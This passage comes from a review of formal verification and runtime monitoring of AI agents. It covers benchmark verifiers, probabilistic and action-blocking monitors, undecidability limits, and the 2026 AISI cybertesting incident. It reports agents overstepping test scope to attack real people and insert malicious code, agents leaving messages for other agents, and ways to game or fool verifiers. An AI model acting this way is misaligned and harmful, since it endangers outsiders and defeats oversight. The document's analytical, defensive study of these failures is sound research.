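If half of all verdicts were passes, a κ of 0.787 would mean agreement on 89 percent of attempts, and 0.465 would mean 73 percent. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. With a different model, GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

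The generated verifiers are mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Official verifiers tend to be too lenient. Of 146 τ²-bench tasks, 33 had an official verifier that accepted at least one attempt with a missing or slightly wrong step, and on another 23 an agent that did nothing got full marks. Zhang and colleagues also cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three benchmarks without solving any task. The official tests ran inside a container that the agent or its code could modify. In the classical definitions, Ψ is outside the environment, so no action can change it. An engineer has to make sure that this is also true of the real system.

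Even a perfect verifier checks only one run at a time. A pass meets only the "optimistic" standard, and as with any testing, repeated passes do not guarantee success on every run.

### Estimating probabilities from behaviour

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, tries to predict runs that have not happened yet. AgentGuard watches an agent at work and builds a Markov decision process, which is a history-independent environment with a probability for each possible next state. A developer defines the states by hand, and the system estimates the probabilities by counting:

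$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{number of times action } a \text{ led from } s \text{ to } s'}{\text{number of times the agent took action } a \text{ in } s}$$

If the agent ran the tests 40 times after writing a patch and they passed 10 times, the estimated probability of "tests passed" is 0.25. A model checker then calculates quantities such as *P*max(◇*success*), the highest probability of success that any way of choosing actions can achieve. Koohestani applied this to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools, as a proof of concept, but did not report how accurate the predictions were.

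*P*max is useful when designing an agent because it is the probability of success if the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose the agent can either search the code first, which leads to a fix 90 percent of the time, or write a patch at once, which works 20 percent of the time. *P*max is then 0.9. But if the agent searches first on only one run in ten, it succeeds on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27 percent of its runs.

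In the follow-up *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) use *P*max(◇*success*) and *P*min(◇*failure*) and suggest that such bounds can serve as "conservative risk indicators". Both bounds describe the most favourable choice of tools. A high *P*min(◇*failure*) justifies an alarm, because even the best choices would often fail. But the actual agent may still fail most of the time when the value is low, so a cautious monitor would need *P*max(◇*failure*).

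Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, avoid the problem by learning a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state under the agent's actual habits. In the bug-fixing example, it would give 27 percent. Their monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. They tried it on an agent that does household tasks in a simulator, using the model GPT-4o-mini:

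| What the monitor does | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent, which then replans | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevents most unsafe behaviour largely by stopping the agent from doing most of its work, which makes it more like the agent that never leaves the depot.

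ProbGuard includes a theorem that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of runs needed was between 185 and about 100,000, depending on the model and the method of estimation. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task, so the theorem does not cover the results in the table.

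The theorem also assumes that the future depends only on the current state as the developer has defined it. One of Wang and colleagues' safety rules is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. In their example, the state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the monitor gives both the same risk. Recording more runs would not fix this. Adding a countdown to the state would, and Wang and colleagues add one for traffic rules with deadlines when they apply the monitor to a driving system.

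Counting, like testing, also misses rare events. Koohestani and colleagues treat any transition they have not observed as impossible. If a command destroys data once in a thousand uses but has not yet done so, their model gives this accident a probability of 0. For the household agent, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation of every transition that the developer considers possible. This keeps the probabilities of those transitions above 0, but the estimates then depend partly on which transitions the developer included.

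TriCEGAR mainly aims to spare developers from defining the states. It sorts recorded situations with a decision tree, choosing at each branch the condition that best predicts the agent's next tool call. The tree can therefore omit information that determines the outcome. The delivery agent *Ag*₁ drives on at the fork whatever it is carrying, so the load does not help to predict its next action, and the tree would leave it out. If the bays are equally likely, the model would give every trip a 1/2 chance of correct delivery, although northern crates always arrive correctly and southern ones never do. The researchers plan to refine the tree whenever model checking produces a counterexample that the logs do not support, but have not built this step yet.

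### Checking each action before it happens

A monitor can give a stronger guarantee if it can block an action. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, define such a monitor with two functions:

$$\Delta:\ S\times\mathcal T\to S,\qquad \Pi:\ S\to\{\text{Allow},\text{Block}\}$$

*S* is the set of states and 𝒯 the set of tool calls. When the agent proposes a call *t* in state *s*, the monitor computes the next state Δ(*s*, *t*) and blocks the call if Π rejects that state. In classical terms, Δ is a deterministic, history-independent state transformer function, and the agent has a maintenance task whose bad states are the ones that Π rejects. The resulting safety envelope holds whatever the language model writes, provided that Δ predicts the relevant effects correctly and the agent cannot bypass the monitor. *Containment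 Verification* takes this approach further by treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions and proving that the surrounding software enforces the rules for every possible output.

Someone still has to write the rules. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a short Python program *p* that allows or refuses an action. It also writes formal conditions for *p*, and a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

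$$\{C_{pre}\}\ p\ \{C_{post}\}$$

This means that if *C*pre holds before *p* runs, *p* will finish and *C*post will hold afterwards. For the email rule, *C*pre could be that the input is a list of addresses, and *C*post could be that *p* allows the email only if every address belongs to the company. If the proof fails, the language model revises *p* and tries again. Once the proof succeeds, *p* checks each action while the agent works.

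The proof covers all possible lists of addresses, which testing could not. But it does not show whether the conditions express what the user wanted, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check this. The proof also assumes that *p* receives the right list, which another language model extracts from the agent's text. In an example in the researchers' prompt, this model turns the name "Dona Jhonson" into an email address that does not appear in the text. If it guessed a company address for an outsider, the proven program would let the email through. The embedding gap therefore occurs in both the rule and the data.

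On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of the attacks from between 50 and 64 percent to zero for each of four language models. The proof probably contributed little to this reduction, because a simpler defence, which asked a language model whether an action broke the rules, also reached zero. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had already stopped succeeding before they added the proof. VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work than the simpler defence did. Agents completed 57 to 85 percent of their tasks with VeriGuard, and 40 to 68 percent with the simpler defence.

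Many rules concern the order of actions, such as "validate a file before using it". Checking these requires a record of earlier actions, unlike checking a rule about a single action. *VIGIL* (2026) converts the tool calls so far into typed events, fills in the general rule with the particular files involved, and checks the resulting temporal formula before each action. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does something similar for European data protection law. It uses existing tools for the checking and adds a new translation of conversations into events that those tools can read.

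Sometimes the monitor cannot be sure of the facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of containing secrets and the second 0.25. A monitor that blocks only messages above 0.5 would let both through. If the two probabilities were independent, the chance of at least one secret would be

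$$1-0.55\times0.75\approx0.59$$

Without that assumption it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The researchers calculate this second kind of upper bound for a whole series of tool calls. Finding the exact worst case takes a linear program of exponential size, so they use a smaller approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. They assume that the classifiers' error rates are correct and that an attacker cannot influence those rates. An attacker might well try to write text that the classifier misreads, but the researchers leave that problem out of scope.

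A monitor that blocks actions can guarantee only maintenance tasks. It cannot ensure that a refund arrives, for example, because it cannot make the model propose the right actions. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate such agents, reports that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements, simulations and audit records.

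### Whose fault is a failure?

An agent can fail because it is faulty or because its task is impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing the two cases. AIProbe generates thousands of variations of an environment, each with a start state and a goal state, and runs the agent in them. A separate planner then searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner finds such a sequence, and to the environment if none exists.

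AIProbe runs the agent to address the verification question and the planner to address the design question. It requires a deterministic environment, where an agent needs only a list of actions, so both questions are about a single run.

The researchers tested agents that had learned by reinforcement or planned with a model, and no language models. These are averages for 10,000 variations of each environment:

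| Environment | Possible | Impossible | Standard agent fails a possible task | Agent lacking key information fails a possible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird (a video game) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

On the lava grid, the standard agent failed more than two-thirds of its tasks, but it completed every task that was possible, so more training could not have improved it. In the aircraft example, the agent that could not sense its distance from the other aircraft did better than the standard one. Mehta and colleagues found that it avoided collisions by flying faster.

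The planner is more reliable when it reports that a task is possible than when it reports that a task is impossible. A plan proves that a task is possible, but proving that none exists takes an exhaustive search. For Flappy Bird, about 7,700 variations timed out. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit, the tool's search reported 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while a plain breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, proved only 20 impossible. The tool's search samples action sequences up to a limited depth, so a plan may still exist when it finds none.

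Blaming the agent can also be unfair. Suppose the lava is on the left in one grid and on the right in another, and the agent's sensors cannot distinguish the two grids. Each grid has a safe plan, so both tasks count as possible, but no deterministic agent with those sensors succeeds in both. The planner can therefore find a plan for every grid without showing that one agent could work in all of them, which is what a designer needs.

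Benchmarks for language models raise the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench's reference solutions in their own set-up, 22 out of 66 failed the official tests. They excluded those tasks because an agent's failure on them might have had nothing to do with the agent. Like the planner in AIProbe, a reference solution that passes proves that at least one run succeeds.

### Learning the missing environment

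An agent may be able to learn the state transformer function when nobody can write it down. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining reactive synthesis with learned world models, which predict what follows each action. Synthesis would then produce an agent that provably satisfies a temporal formula in the learned model. The paper's example is a warehouse robot with the task ◇*delivered* ∧ □¬*collision*.

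When the robot encounters something new, it would go through a loop:

1. A language model proposes a formal specification, or splits the task into smaller ones.
2. It writes a program that describes how this part of the warehouse seems to work.
3. A model checker tests the program against the specification and reports any counterexample.
4. The language model revises the program, and planning, learning or synthesis derives a rule for the robot from it.
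5. The robot follows the rule, collects new data and starts again.

This is a research agenda without experiments. Its main difficulty is that a proof about the learned model applies to the warehouse only to the extent that the model is accurate. Suppose that for every action, the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most ε. The probability of a collision within *k* steps can then differ by up to *k*ε between the model and the warehouse. If ε = 0.001, a proof that the robot has a 99 percent chance of avoiding collisions for 100 steps in the model guarantees only an 89 percent chance in the warehouse.

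Such a bound is hardest to obtain where the robot has seldom been. In Delgrange's example, the robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen also use that route. The verifier would have to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. Safe policy improvement, an existing method, accepts a new rule only if it is an improvement in every model consistent with the data. Much like the set-valued τ, it handles ignorance by requiring success in every possible case. But it needs a lot of data, and the established versions work only for small sets of states.

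Delgrange also lets the language model rewrite the specification, for example when a blocked corridor makes part of it impossible to satisfy. This is risky because a weaker specification is easier to prove. If the new formula no longer requires the parcel to arrive, a robot that never delivers it can still satisfy the formula. In the classical definitions, the task stays fixed while the designer looks for an agent, so a person would have to approve each change to the formula before a proof about it could count as a proof about the original task.

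## What can verification not establish, however the terms are defined?

No algorithm can check every possible agent, even when the task formula is right and the model of the environment is accurate. A proof covers only the states and transitions in the model, so a real agent may still fail in a way the model leaves out.

### Why no algorithm can check every agent

Rice's theorem (1953) states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not, such as never outputting a negative number. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can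 check by counting them.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies the theorem to agents. In Jilk's model, the agent acts, receives a percept, acts again, and so on. The rules of good behaviour are a set *G* of acceptable histories. If *P*(*h*) is the agent's action after history *h*, the agent is good when

$$h\,P(h)\,x\in G\quad\text{for every }h\in G\text{ and every percept }x$$

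Jilk argues that being good is a non-trivial property of agents whenever the rules forbid something but always leave the agent an acceptable way to continue. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every agent whether it is good.

The argument has a gap because Jilk's condition requires an acceptable action for each possible next percept, but the agent has to act before the percept arrives. Suppose the rule is to call every coin toss correctly. There is a right call for each result, so the condition holds, but no agent can be sure of making the right call. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore correct for every agent. The theorem holds if at least one program always obeys the rules and at least one does not.

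The undecidability proof for runs of unlimited length put an arbitrary program inside the environment, but the program can also go inside the agent. Suppose a mail-sorting robot must never shred a letter. Before it handles its *k*-th letter, it runs a program *Q* for *k* steps, and it shreds the letter if *Q* has stopped by then. The robot is safe exactly when *Q* never stops, so a method that could decide whether any such robot is safe would solve the halting problem. Someone who understands every line of the robot's program may still be unable to tell whether the robot is safe.

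Some of these robots are safe even though a given formal system cannot prove it. If a correct system could prove the safety of every safe robot, one could search through all its proofs while running *Q*. Either the search would find a proof or *Q* would stop, which would again solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A stronger formal system may be able to prove a robot safe when a weaker one cannot, but there will be other safe robots that it cannot prove safe.

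### Ways around the theorem

An engineer does not have to check every possible agent. Jilk accepts that people may prove a particular agent good, although they would need a new proof after every change to its code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. If no component of a mail robot can operate the shredder, for example, no combination of them can shred a letter. Combining such components gives infinitely many robots that are safe by construction.

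The other solution is to limit the length of runs, as in a bounded environment. Melo and colleagues point out that the limit has to cover the whole run. A language model may stop after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), but the harness can keep calling it indefinitely. The same problem arises with the mail robot, which makes each decision in a finite time but may go on sorting letters forever.

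A limit on the number of steps an agent can run also rules out a well-known way to fool a verifier, in which the agent runs the verifier on its own program and misbehaves exactly when the verifier accepts it. An agent limited to a million steps cannot do this if the verifier needs more. The verifier therefore has to be able to compute for longer than the agent, so checking can take a great deal of computation. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but running that many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

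*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that developers probably won't build the first general AI from checkable parts. It estimates at most about a 9 percent chance that they will design it with safety in mind from the start, and concludes that they will have to deal with an arbitrary program. This is a reasonable worry about how companies work, but it reads more into Rice's theorem than it proves. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and does not show that any particular program is uncheckable. A carelessly built system may still have a safety proof, though nobody can count on finding it.

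### Does fixed computation per token limit agents?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that agents built on language models face a much lower limit. However hard the question is, a model performs roughly *N*²*d* arithmetic operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. The paper concludes that if a task needs more than roughly *N*²*d* operations, a model or an agent built on it will "unavoidably hallucinate", and that such an agent cannot check another agent's answer to the task either.

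One of the paper's examples is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about *n*³ operations by the usual method. But the prompt has to contain 2*n*² numbers, so its length *N* is at least 2*n*², and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴. By the paper's measure, the model therefore has more than enough operations. The proof relies on a theorem that some problems solvable in *n*³ steps are not solvable in *n*² steps, but the theorem does not show that matrix multiplication is one of them.

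A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, is limited in what it can do in one go, mainly because it can perform few operations in sequence. It has a fixed number of layers and does most of its work in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes results showing that, under standard assumptions, no transformer that answers immediately can solve the one-way-street problem on maps of every size. Verifying a reactive agent reduces to this problem when the model lists its states.

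The limit changes when the model writes out intermediate steps, because it can read each token it has written before producing the next. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step still involves the same limited computation, and that models have too few tokens for many tasks. The first point is weak, because each step an ordinary computer takes is also very simple. The second is sound, since moving 20 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, which may be more than a model is allowed to write.

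An agent can avoid writing out all the moves by having the model write a program of a few lines and calling a tool to run it. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, which undermines their claim about agents.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this reply in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. A single fixed-precision transformer cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. But for any Turing machine, one can build an agent that simulates it, using such transformers, an external memory, simple tools and a loop. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine.

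They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. On expressions with 30 operations, an agent that did one operation at a time was right 18 to 35 percentage points more often than the same model answering in a single response. On short expressions the agent was sometimes worse, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

Extra steps also cost money and time. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, study a family of computations on *n* items for which the smallest possible number of model calls grows like

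$$\frac{n^2}{C+S}+n$$

where *C* is the number of items that fit in the model's context and *S* the number that fit in its outside memory. Leaving out constant factors, 1,000 items take about 2,000 calls if there is room for 1,000 of them, and about 100,000 calls if there is room for only ten. With too little memory, the agent has to keep recomputing what it has forgotten.

Running an agent in a loop frees it from the limits of a single response, but also makes Rice's theorem apply again. If an agent with unlimited memory and time can imitate any Turing machine, no algorithm can check all such agents. Limiting the agent's memory and number of calls makes verification decidable again, but also prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

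### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Sikka and Sikka's example of a hard checking task is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say that to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a checker would have to compare it with all 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. They assume that the checker may not use any shortcuts. But a program can avoid comparing every route by keeping only the shortest path for each set of visited cities and each last city. This takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

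The difficulty also depends on the claim. If an agent claims that its route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, anyone can check this by adding 20 distances. Even a claim that the route is the shortest can have a short proof, or certificate. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, so if the route joins each city to its two nearest neighbours, no other route can be shorter. Most shortest routes have no certificate this simple, and if all of them had a short certificate of any kind, NP and coNP would be equal.

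Agent verification has the same asymmetry, since a failing run is quick to check but a guarantee may have no short proof. If a short proof exists, a small proof checker can confirm it, however much computation it took to find. Sikka and Sikka's warning therefore applies best to a harness in which one model simply reads another's work and approves it in a single response.

### Proofs that leave out part of the world

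Winikoff illustrates the gap between model and world with a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. To prove that it always finishes, Winikoff defines a measure of the remaining work:

$$M=\frac h2+\sum_{\ell}w(\ell)$$

Here *h* is the amount of rubbish the robot is carrying, and *w*(ℓ) is the amount it has recorded at location ℓ. An unexplored location counts as one unit more than the largest possible amount. Picking up four units lowers the sum by four and raises *h*/2 by two, so *M* falls by two. Emptying the load into a bin and inspecting an unexplored location also lower *M*. Moving does not change *M*, but the robot never moves twice in a row. *M* therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the robot carries nothing and has recorded every location as clean.

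The proof depended on the unstated assumptions that bins existed and that the robot's records were correct. In tests, the robot failed when either assumption was false. If it had recorded rubbish where there was none, it kept trying to pick it up forever, and *M* stopped falling. If it had recorded a dirty location as clean, *M* reached zero and the robot stopped with rubbish still on the floor. If there were no bins, it had nowhere to take its load.

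Winikoff also points to failures that don't come from the program. He cites an analysis of about 1,100 deaths caused by computer failures up to 1992, which attributes over 90 percent of them to faulty interaction between people and computers and at most 3 percent to software bugs. Checking the program against its specification would have prevented few of these deaths. The figures are old, and formal methods may still help with the other cases, because a model can include people. Winikoff describes researchers who modelled both an aircraft's cockpit system and the pilot's understanding of it, and used model checking to find situations where the two differ.

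Once someone has stated an assumption, others can test it. Winikoff ran the rubbish robot from all 35,840,000 starting configurations in a small range, which took just under 44 minutes. A hundred random tests had revealed only two kinds of error, but a thousand revealed all four that the exhaustive search found on grids with bins. He suggests linking tests to proofs by changing one thing at a time:

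1. Compare selected tests of the program with an exhaustive test of small cases, to see whether the selection misses errors.
2. Run the same small cases on the program and on the abstract model, to see whether the model leaves something out.
3. Compare the small cases on the model with a full proof, to see whether larger cases behave differently.

A monitor can also check assumptions while the agent works. The robot could weigh its load after each pick-up, so that it doesn't keep trying forever to collect rubbish that isn't there. It could also inspect every location again before stopping. But a monitor can check only the assumptions that someone has thought of and that its sensors can test, and it may detect a false assumption too late to prevent harm.

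Jilk argues that nobody can guarantee good outcomes in the physical world, because that would require a complete model of physics and of the people the agent meets. A guarantee requires less than this, because the set-valued function τ only has to include everything that may happen, not predict what will. For example, an engineer who cannot forecast the wind can still prove that a drone will land safely in any wind up to a stated speed. That guarantee depends on the wind not exceeding that speed, so Jilk is right that guarantees about the physical world are never unconditional.

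Jilk also warns against proofs about an agent's intentions. Suppose one component of a robot can output only "good" or "bad", and it always outputs "good". This is easy to prove, but the robot's behaviour depends on what the other components do with the output. Jilk directs this criticism at the approach Dennis and Fisher used for satellites. Their proofs were more informative than the one in this example, but they still covered only the agent's beliefs and decisions.

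### Where a test environment ended

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both state that nine of these were among the 43 runs with the model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

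AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed test system. AISI had not expected them to use that access against outsiders. Under the basic definitions, the agents' environment included the internet and the people on it, but the designers had in mind only the simulated network.

A proof based on the smaller environment would not have revealed the danger, because in a model with no outside computers, the formula "the agent never attacks an outside computer" is true of every agent. The task also lacked a maintenance condition, since AISI had not told the agents to stay within the simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope.

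The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left online. The definition of a run assumes that every run begins in the same initial state *e*₀, but AISI could reset only its own computers between runs, not the internet.

An agent's own view of where the test ends is not a reliable safeguard. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

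In four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated, the designers had made a false assumption about the connection. They told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that such incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring did raise an alarm, but only on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

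AISI is now introducing monitors that can block actions during a test and finer control over internet access. AISI (2026) also concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the idea of a safety envelope, which requires engineers to enforce the environment's boundary rather than assume it holds.

### Thinking takes time, and agents are part of the world

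In the basic model, the environment does not change while the agent computes its next action. But a real car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres while its program computes for half a second. Jilk suggests adding symbols for doing nothing and for the passing of time. The modeller can then divide time into short steps and have the agent return "no action yet" until its program finishes. This way, verification also covers the agent's speed, as in Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality. A proof that holds for a program on a fast processor may therefore fail for the same program on a slow one.

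The basic model also places the agent outside its environment. The agent's actions change the state, but nothing can change the function *Ag*. In reality, the agent's program is stored on a computer that can break, lose power or come under someone else's control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game from outside with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to affect.

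An agent that is part of the world cannot keep a complete model of that world in memory. If the agent has *m* bits of memory, it can be in 2ᵐ internal states. The world contains those *m* bits and at least one more, so it has at least 2ᵐ⁺¹ states, and the agent cannot have a different internal state for each. A verifier with a larger computer can avoid this problem when it models a small agent, but not when it has to model the whole world, including itself.

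An embedded agent may also change its own program or the software that evaluates it, as with the benchmark tests that agents could modify. A modeller can handle this by storing the program's text in the environment's state and treating the computer that executes it as the fixed agent. Any state in which the program has been altered can then count as a bad state in an ordinary maintenance task. But the modeller now has to describe the computer and everything that can affect it, which may be far more complicated than the original task.

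An agent that can write programs may also build other agents. To follow a rule that it must build only good ones, it would have to decide whether each new program is good, which no algorithm can do in general. Jilk considers a "governor", a program that blocks any action that breaks the rules, and suggests requiring every new agent to have the same governor as its maker. This would exclude new agents with different sensors or actions, because the governor's rules would not cover them. The original governor would also have to recognise which actions correctly install a copy of itself, and Jilk leaves open whether any algorithm can do that.
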